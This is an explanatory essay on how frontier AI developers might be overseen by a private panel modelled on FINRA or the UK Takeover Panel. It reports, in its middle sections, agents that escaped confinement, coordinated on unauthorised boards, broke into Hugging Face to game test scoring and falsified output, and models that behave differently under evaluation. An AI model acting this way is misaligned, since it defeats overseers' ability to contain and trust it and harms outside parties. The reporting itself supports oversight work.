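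The plan drew praise from people who seldom agree, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and David Sacks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear route to a mandatory system. Hassabis gives no date for that change, and FINRA's history suggests that it could take a long time. The law that allowed the first such body for brokers dates from 1938. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join one until 1983.

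*We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, published in Tech Trenches, objects that the developers would fund the body and help write its first tests. Hassabis says the body should "eventually" build tests that the developers have not seen, so that they cannot train a model to pass them. The article calls for these secret tests from the first day, public funding, and a statute or public rule-making process to govern the threshold. It says the body could hire the engineers it needs from the developers if it paid enough. Thomas estimates that they would cost a million dollars each, and taxpayers might object to paying that much.

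Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, at the Council on Foreign Relations, propose that no AI company fund the work of defining what "safe" means, though developers could pay for shared testing equipment. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators with banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their investments before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

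The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan inside the government. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but its funding and what it would test remained unclear. Thomas thinks the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack.

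In early September the administration was reportedly still considering a body of this kind, but the accord at the end of that month did not create one. FARO and Thomas's SRO also remain proposals. The binding parts of Thomas's plan and the mandatory stage of Hassabis's would need legislation. Hassabis had hoped his body would be running before the end of 2026. The most concrete step towards it is the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up themselves.

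### A public regulator instead

In an essay in June, Amodei said he wants the government to make the final decision on releasing frontier models. He compared them to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and let it block or reverse a model's release. Under Anthropic's fuller plan (2026), developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they found and answer to an agency that could act on the results. Under OpenAI's blueprint of the same month, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision, evaluators could not stop a release.

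Sacks called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers went ahead, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). That objection applies to any test a model must pass before release, including the mandatory stage of the Hassabis plan, which Sacks preferred to direct regulation. A private body might shorten the wait by paying for more testers, but models would still have to wait.

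The rivals agree on more than these exchanges suggest. Altman prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but he, Hassabis and Amodei all accept outside testing before release, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) observes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's plan "excellent". They disagree mainly over who can refuse a release on the first day. Even there, the aviation model is not purely governmental, because the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work.

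A Californian bill, SB 813, would instead have a state commission set standards and license private "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies. A company that passed would gain some protection from liability. The bill was still pending when Thomas criticised it in April 2026. He objected that AI companies would have no direct part in writing the standards, so the commission would lack their knowledge. He also objected that participation would be voluntary, so a careless developer could stay out. Leveson's design for the press also relied on a legal advantage for publishers that joined, but most large ones stayed out.

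These proposals are modelled on American bodies, by far the most often FINRA, except for Altman's, which is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. None uses the Takeover Panel as its model.

### FINRA beside the Takeover Panel

FINRA and the Panel both rely on financial industry expertise, but they differ in nearly every other way that would matter to an AI developer.

| | Takeover Panel | FINRA |
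|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone involved in a bid that the Code covers | More than 3,000 brokerage firms, all of them compulsory members |
| Supervisor | No government agency, though courts can review its decisions | The SEC |
| Who approves the rules | The Panel's own Code Committee | The SEC, which can also change them |
| Usual way of working | Rulings before and during a bid | Inspections, followed by disciplinary cases |
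| Appeals | Hearings Committee, Takeover Appeal Board | FINRA itself, the SEC, federal court |
| Heaviest sanction | A ban on help with takeovers for a set period | Permanent exclusion from the business |

Needing the SEC's approval does not necessarily make FINRA slower. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months, according to Thomas, while the Panel's most recent set took about seven months from the start of consultation. The two figures may not cover the same stages, since FINRA must also draft a rule before seeking SEC approval. Still, they give little support to the idea that a private body can write rules quickly only if it is unsupervised.

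A bigger difference is that a banker can ask the Panel whether a purchase is allowed and get a binding answer before making it. FINRA mostly inspects firms and punishes them for what they have already done, which suits a regulator with thousands of members in broadly similar businesses. Thomas expects AI enforcement to consist mainly of examination too, along with tests before release. Neither he nor Hassabis describes a way for a developer to get a quick ruling on a doubtful case, such as whether a small update needs new tests. Such rulings are probably the part of the Panel most worth copying, and either design could include them.

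### How well FINRA has policed its own industry

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the firms that traded on it. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 a scandal broke over dealers who avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, rather than an eighth. On a thousand shares, the wider gap was worth at least an extra $125 to the dealers.

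In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to enforce its rules properly and that dealers had gained undue influence over it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The association had to accept 14 undertakings, one of which called for substantial public representation in its governance. FINRA's board now has twelve public members and ten industry members.

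On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors hold a majority on its board again. They would outnumber public governors by one or two, and could also hold the majority on the nominating and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when the association sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff and the SEC would protect its independence.

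That argument has some merit, but the timing is a problem for anyone who wants to copy FINRA. Thomas calls independent governors a primary defence against capture and cites FINRA's board as an example. An AI body could start with the same safeguard, then apply to remove it once the scandal that prompted it had faded. Congress could prevent this by requiring an independent majority in the statute.

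FINRA, like the Takeover Panel, oversees investment bankers. Tech Trenches reports that Andrew Tuch, who teaches law at Washington University, reviewed all of FINRA's disciplinary cases between 2008 and 2013 and found sanctions against only eighteen investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. Few sanctions can also mean that bankers behave well, and the Panel's five cold-shoulderings in 58 years are ambiguous in the same way. But the Panel's staff deal with bankers throughout a bid and can correct them on the spot. FINRA relies much more on discipline, so a lack of cases is stronger evidence that its oversight is failing.

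Other critics think FINRA is too lenient with its members. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who said some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a securities-litigation consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified.

Thomas replies that the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives and consistently found that its advantages outweigh its known weaknesses. He also expects a dozen AI companies to be easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid. But a regulator with so few members would depend more on the fees of each one. Brokerages paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, spread over so many firms that it could afford to lose almost any of them.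 In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulators in AI but concludes from finance that they cannot replace public oversight.

### Giving public power to a private body

Congress could not simply copy the Takeover Panel. Under a constitutional principle called private nondelegation, Congress generally may not give a private body the power to coerce people unless public officials keep the final authority. The Panel writes binding rules that no minister approves. An American body could draft the same rules, but a government agency would have to approve them before they took effect. Thomas adds that some courts have suggested the agency must also be able to edit the rules.

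In the leading recent case, FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A brokerage can hardly do business outside FINRA, so expulsion amounted to a government decision to close it. After FINRA changed its rules to wait for the SEC before expelling a firm, a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner.

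That solution would be harder to apply to AI. If a panel's refusal to allow the release of a dangerous model had no effect until an agency reviewed it, the developer might release the model in the meantime. The Takeover Panel's rulings normally stay in force while the losing side appeals. A short hold on one model does much less damage to a company than expulsion, and an American court might allow it, but the Alpine case does not settle the question. The Cato Institute article suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a model may go on sale with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

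Its author's deeper concern is that a loosely supervised private regulator would use public power without answering to the public, while a tightly supervised one would acquire the approvals and delays it was created to avoid. He would therefore split the work among several private bodies, such as one for hacking risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks under the health department. These bodies could develop and run tests, but an agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or keep a model off the market.

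This fits the law well but frontier models less well. A single general-purpose model can write computer code and answer questions about viruses, so its developer would need to satisfy several bodies at once, and a failure at any of them could delay the release. Still, the proposal limits what any one captured body could do.

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for limited government, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a regulator would be unconstitutional no matter how closely it was supervised. He relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise federal executive power are appointed. The President nominates senior officials and the Senate confirms them. FINRA's officers examine firms and enforce federal law without going through any such process, so Morgan considers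 FINRA itself unconstitutional too. His organisation made the argument in court in the summer of 2026, in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

Morgan objects to the central feature of Thomas's plan, a private board that no President can dismiss. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas regards such a board as the best protection left against political interference. Morgan believes the Constitution forbids officials whom the President cannot dismiss. FINRA is still operating, so Morgan's view has not prevailed, but a legislator would be unwise to assume that it never will.

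Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, proposes reducing the legal risk by limiting the private body to testing, investigating and recommending. A federal supervisor would approve or rewrite the binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Under his proposal, any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Such a body would probably survive in court, but it would be much weaker than the Takeover Panel, whose staff can give both sides of a bid a binding ruling on the day they ask for one.

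### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement among AI developers to delay releasing their models could look like such a restriction. The American broadcasters learned that serving the public is no defence.

The risk depends on what the developers agree to do. A shared test for biological risk keeps a model off the market only if it fails, and each company can still build as fast as it likes. An agreement to slow down directly restricts the output of every company that joins. Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to run such tests and also to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) features that power prominently.

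Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September 2026, claiming that public support for slower AI development by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A self-regulatory body without legal protection would give future plaintiffs stronger evidence, because a signed rulebook is better evidence of a conspiracy than public statements that happen to agree.

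The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts this question and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the competition authorities. An exemption could become a cover for a cartel of the largest developers. But guidance mainly describes what the authorities themselves will tolerate, and it does not stop private customers from suing, as they did in the September case.

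FINRA avoids the problem because Congress put its system into law, and Thomas wants the same for AI. Until Congress acts, he suggests that the President use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and protect the participants from antitrust claims. Developers could then write testing guidelines for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* also treats antitrust as the main legal limit on self-regulation and recommends using government purchasing as an incentive. However, a company that sold mainly to consumers might decide to do without federal contracts.

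Under Trump's accord, the companies meet regularly to agree on standards. His approval does not change the antitrust laws, and official approval did not protect the broadcasters from them.

### Britain and the European Union

The British Parliament faces none of these constitutional limits. It gave the Takeover Panel power to make binding rules without ministerial approval, and it could do the same for an AI panel, with whatever protection from competition law it thought necessary. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had published no frontier AI bill. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

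The European Union has chosen public regulation. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, with extra ones for the most capable models, and the European Commission can fine developers that break them. Practitioners still have some influence through a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting developers and others. A company can follow the code to show that it is complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but is still bound by the Act.

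## Whether practitioners could judge AI models quickly and independently

The Takeover Panel can often rule on the day a bank asks, because the question is narrow and the parties supply the facts. An AI panel would face some questions like that. But the question people most want it to decide, whether a model is too dangerous to release, is broad and hard to settle from documents.

### Which questions a panel could answer in days

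A panel would have four main kinds of decision to make.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a risk threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon? | Long tests of what the model can do | Weeks or months |
| Are its safeguards good enough for release? | Repeated attempts to get round them | Days to refuse, weeks to approve |
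| Must the company halt something after an incident? | What happened, and whether it could soon happen again | Hours or days for a temporary halt |
| May the company depart from its own safety policy? | The wording of the policy and the company's reasons | Days, unless the change itself needs testing |

These are rough estimates, based on how long outside evaluators take now. Much of this work is done by METR, a non-profit. In early 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of its publications. The assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents in use inside four developers, lasted a month. Even checking a written argument can take a long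 time. Anthropic's risk report dated from February, and METR (2026) published its review of one section on 8 May.

A refusal can be much quicker than an approval. If a tester finds a reliable way round a model's safeguards, the panel can block the release the next day. A week without finding one is only weak evidence that the safeguards will hold, because outsiders may have months to look for one. The panel could still give a quick provisional ruling, for example by letting the developer release the model to a few hundred vetted customers while testing continues.

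Ruling on requests to depart from a safety policy would be the work most like the Takeover Panel's daily business. If a developer had promised to test every new model for six weeks but wanted to release a slightly altered version after two weeks, an AI panel could read the promise, ask what had changed and decide within days. But if the developer wanted to drop a safeguard because a rival operates without it, the panel would have to work out how much danger that would add, which would require long testing.

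A temporary halt is the easiest decision to make quickly, because the panel does not need to know why something went wrong. A mistaken halt does little harm if it stops an in-house experiment for three days, but much more if it withdraws a model that thousands of businesses use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

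Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that OpenAI later told a security conference that agents had been using such message boards in training since May. This does not establish when OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's non-profit obligations, writes that the agents "regain[ed]" access to the internet before the attack. It also lists decisions that OpenAI's staff faced, including what to do on discovering that models were coordinating to escape confinement, and how soon to resume work with the same models after a partial fix. Its account suggests that staff knew of a problem before July.

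A panel that had heard about it then could have done the most good, by barring further runs until OpenAI had closed the gap and an outsider had checked the fix. The question would have been narrow enough for the panel to rule on within days. But the panel would have heard about it only if OpenAI had been required to report it, since nobody outside the company had any reason to complain.

The main events took place between 7 and 13 July. An agent opened a new message board on 8 July, and more than fifty others posted on it within a few hours. After one agent found a way to access Hugging Face's data, hundreds were using it within hours. Not For Private Gain counts more than 17,000 individual actions over one weekend. No panel of people could have kept up with this. A panel could have helped only by ruling in advance, for example by setting a standing condition that a test must stop automatically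 if agents communicate outside approved channels.

After 13 July, a panel could have acted in the ordinary way. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued past that date, so suspending the models involved might have prevented further damage. The panel could also have told OpenAI to preserve its records and warn anyone affected. This depends on what OpenAI knew that week and whether it had to tell anyone.

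On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It had suspended access to the model. In late July, OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and The Decoder reported the company's explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI itself decided when, and on what conditions, it could use the models again, but a panel could have made that decision.

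METR called on 28 July for independent researchers to investigate incidents of this kind. OpenAI then let in two METR staff and Greenblatt, who works for the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. They had published the report by 27 August. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. Fewer were looking for particular answers. A repair that only hid the answers better would therefore not stop an agent that wants to tamper with the marking.

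The investigation was quick and useful, but OpenAI had agreed only to a limited scope. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread or whether the planned repairs were adequate. They also could not examine events before 7 July or after 13 July. A panel deciding whether to lift a halt would have needed answers on almost all of this. It could have used METR's report as a starting point and ordered a second investigation into the rest.

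The case is also evidence against having a panel rule only on releases, because most of the attack came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and METR had published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of that model on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack.

### What test results can prove

When Dave King said he had deleted his emails about Rangers, the Takeover Panel got them from his broker. Share registers, bank records and brokers' files are mostly outside a suspect's control, and inspecting them does not change them. Evidence about an AI model comes mainly from tests, which the developer often runs itself, and the model may behave differently if there are signs that it is being tested.

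Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has shown in joint work with OpenAI that models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects how they behave, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, but the tester can no longer assume that it will behave as well elsewhere.

Models also cheat, and testers do not catch all of it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automatic monitor to count cheating attempts in its own tests, and treated the total as a minimum because the monitor could miss some. In one hacking test, which staff had mistakenly made impossible to pass, the model kept going and tried to reach the institute's own test systems from outside. This set off a security alert but did no damage. At OpenAI, more than 7 per cent of the records that Greenblatt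 and his colleagues studied contained output that agents had deliberately falsified. These falsifications were easy to spot, but later models may hide theirs better. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for UK AISI, that AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. A panel's evidence would come from these audits, monitoring and investigations.

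Testing can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during hacking tests at two outside testing firms. Testers sometimes reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a panel that ran its own tests would need containment at least as good as the developer's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company during training. It sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the July dates support its argument.

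A panel could make its task more manageable by judging the developer's argument instead of measuring the danger itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for instance, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Judging an argument is close to what a tribunal does, and it leaves the burden of proof on the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would go further and break a developer's case into specific claims that evaluators can try to disprove. A single record can refute the claim that "models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use", but not the claim that "the model is safe".

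### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. This arrangement comes closest to giving outsiders the evidence a panel would need. In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

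Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed. But in negotiations both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They kept seeking it until at least 5 October, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators.

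Anthropic let in a team from METR in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models).

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with continuing access promised | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
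| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Agreed topics and materials; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Conclusions | Anthropic cannot veto them | Apollo and Transluce write their own, within limits on what they may publish |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can ask for them for confidential information |
| Disclosing the limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how limits affected theirs |

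METR has better terms at Anthropic than OpenAI gives its assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe METR's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

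The worst of OpenAI's terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, at least one of which Transluce will examine. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was of this kind, so Transluce could not have told the public what it found about a similar one. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's complete findings.

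Employees could also provide evidence, but Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A worried employee might well stay silent under those rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

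OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work is worth having, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Some restrictions are reasonable, since publishing an unfixed security hole would help attackers. In September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

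METR's experience at Anthropic shows that good access does not guarantee a report that outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader cannot tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusions.

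A statutory panel could have read the full version in private, as the Takeover Panel reads confidential documents about bids. That would work only if none of the panel's members came from the other developers Anthropic was worried about.

### Who could sit on a panel

The Takeover Panel can take its head on loan from Deutsche Bank because the bank advises bidders and rarely competes with them. An AI panel would borrow people from direct rivals of the company it was judging. If it had one member from each of five developers and had to decide whether to delay one developer's release by a month, that developer's member would have to step aside. The other four would work for companies that would benefit from the delay, and they would learn their rival's secrets while judging the case.

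Rivals might also be too lenient with each other. If Google's member accepts weak evidence from OpenAI, OpenAI's member may later do the same for Google. The Press Complaints Commission had this problem with the editors who sat on it.

Rivals could more plausibly test each other's models than judge them. A rival has a strong motive to find faults, and others can check any fault it demonstrates. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do such testing. Thomas would instead place secondees on the committees that draft technical rules and have the organisation's own full-time staff run the tests.

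Former employees have no current employer to favour, but many still own shares in the developer they left. If a panel member held $5 million in such shares, a ruling that delayed a model and cut the company's value by 2 per cent would cost her $100,000. Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A panel could require members to sell, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a ban on shares in any developer would exclude many of the people with recent experience. A long gap between jobs would reduce loyalty to the former employer, but after two years, members' knowledge of AI systems would be well out of date.

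High pay at developers adds to the problem. An engineer may treat a panel seat as a short break between jobs there, and will not want to antagonize possible employers. The panel could match the salary but could not offer shares in a company that might soon be worth a trillion dollars.

Independent evaluators have these ties too. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. He argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

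The last point is the most serious, because it does not depend on anyone's character. METR's record on bias is better than Gyges's argument suggests. It takes no payment from OpenAI for its investigations, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it rejected Anthropic's reasoning in the May review. But METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, and is one of only a few organisations able to do so. The panel would lose its best outside evaluator if it appointed METR's staff, and would often have to rely on METR's evidence if it did not.

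Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is paying Faculty, a firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate it, and has said that the arrangement should not work this way, according to a headline Stan links to. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be valuable, but it is closer to consultancy than to oversight because it is mainly for the company's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety.

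### Nobody decides who counts as an auditor

The White House accord calls for outside auditors but does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes it for not specifying what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on auditors' work. She also warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively.

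Desai's complaint is correct, though she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from the rules she wants. Accreditation already exists for some kinds of AI audit, but an accredited firm may not be able to tell whether a model might help with a biological attack. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors each have skills the other lacks. If a panel insisted on the auditors' usual credentials, it could exclude METR and admit firms that have never tested a frontier model.

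A panel could accredit evaluators itself, partly by testing whether they find faults that its staff have planted. It could build on existing work, such as the standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, under which Transluce will report the conditions of its work. Thomas suggests licensing individuals as well. Each developer would appoint safety officers to sign off its tests, and an officer who signed something false could lose their licence and be barred from doing the same job elsewhere. This would give safety staff a professional reason to resist their employer.

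### Practitioners or civil servants

The best argument for practitioners is that they know what to look for. Three experienced people spent six days at OpenAI and gathered the material for a better explanation of the agents' behaviour than the one first reported. An official who had never trained a model might not have known which records to request. Practitioners can also explain weaknesses in a developer's reasoning in terms its engineers will take seriously. After its May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report as they had discussed.

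This argument applies more to the staff than to the people who make the final decision. Thomas thinks members of the governing board need to understand AI but do not need to be leading scientists. He would prefer people with judgment and experience of challenging companies, more like activist investors than eminent academics. That would make the pool of candidates much larger and make it possible to exclude anyone with shares in a developer.

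Britain's AI Security Institute weakens the argument further. It is part of the government, and its researchers test frontier models and publish technical work on how oversight could fail. The state can evidently hire some good people, but it is less certain that it could hire enough of them at civil service pay to examine every important model.

The best argument against having practitioners judge AI models is that nobody at the hearing would have both the motive and the knowledge to expose their mistakes. In a contested takeover bid, the losing side has both. When a developer asks an AI panel to approve a model, the people who might suffer from a mistake do not know that the hearing is taking place. Thomas expects rivals to want each other scrutinised, and they might, but they could not see the confidential evidence. The panel could appoint someone to argue against the developer in each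 case, but that person would probably also come from the same small group of practitioners.

Expertise also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Engineers may be able to estimate that a model adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, but they have no special authority to decide that the public should bear that risk. An official is no better a judge of that question, but she answers to a minister whom voters can remove. The objection is much weaker for a three-day halt, which the panel can reverse, than for a decision to release a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

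## What would make AI developers obey a panel, and what the law would have to supply

An AI panel that ordered a three-day halt would need a way to make the developer comply. People usually obey the Takeover Panel because British banks and brokers must turn away anyone it cold-shoulders, and it can go to court against those who do not need their services. An AI panel would have to find other firms that could refuse developers something they need, or depend much more on the courts.

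### Who could turn a developer away

A gatekeeper is useful only if the developer needs it, it is reasonably independent of the developer, and the law can make it refuse. No candidate does well on all three.

| Gatekeeper | Does the developer need it? | Is it independent? | Can the law make it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Anthropic does, Google does not | Often not | Yes, and quickly |
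| Chip suppliers | Yes, for future models | Less and less | Yes, but too late to stop a current model |
| Insurers | Not at present | Mostly | Only if developers must have insurance |
| Government buyers | Some developers do | Not if they rely on the model | Yes, if ministers are willing |
| Large customers | Yes, as a group | Mostly | Yes, where they already have a regulator |

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the closest equivalent to the City's banks. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic could not quickly find that much computing power elsewhere.

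When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so a ban that cut the share price by a tenth would cost Amazon $16 billion on paper. Both companies also sell models that compete with Anthropic's and might be glad to see its models withdrawn. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such stakes, which big technology companies also hold in OpenAI, as hedges on their own AI work. Anthropic warns investors that these conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

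City banks are not neutral either, since their clients pay them, but they obey a cold-shouldering because their licences are worth far more to them than one client. Cloud providers have no such licence to lose, so an AI statute would need heavy penalties for any that ignored the panel. The Financial Conduct Authority requires a British bank to stop acting for a client it reasonably suspects of breaking the Code, even if the Panel has never named that client. The AI statute should not copy this rule, because it would let Google cut off a rival on suspicion. Cloud providers should refuse service only when the panel has named both the model and the service.

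Even then, the ban would work unevenly. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so no outside host could refuse it service. Some developers also rent computing capacity from each other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with other companies' filings and found that SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, was among Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts.

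Chip suppliers are also becoming investors. Nvidia put $10 billion into a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares to the company's suppliers, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC also took part, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Suppliers could refuse to deliver next year's chips, but a dangerous model would keep running on the chips the developer already had.

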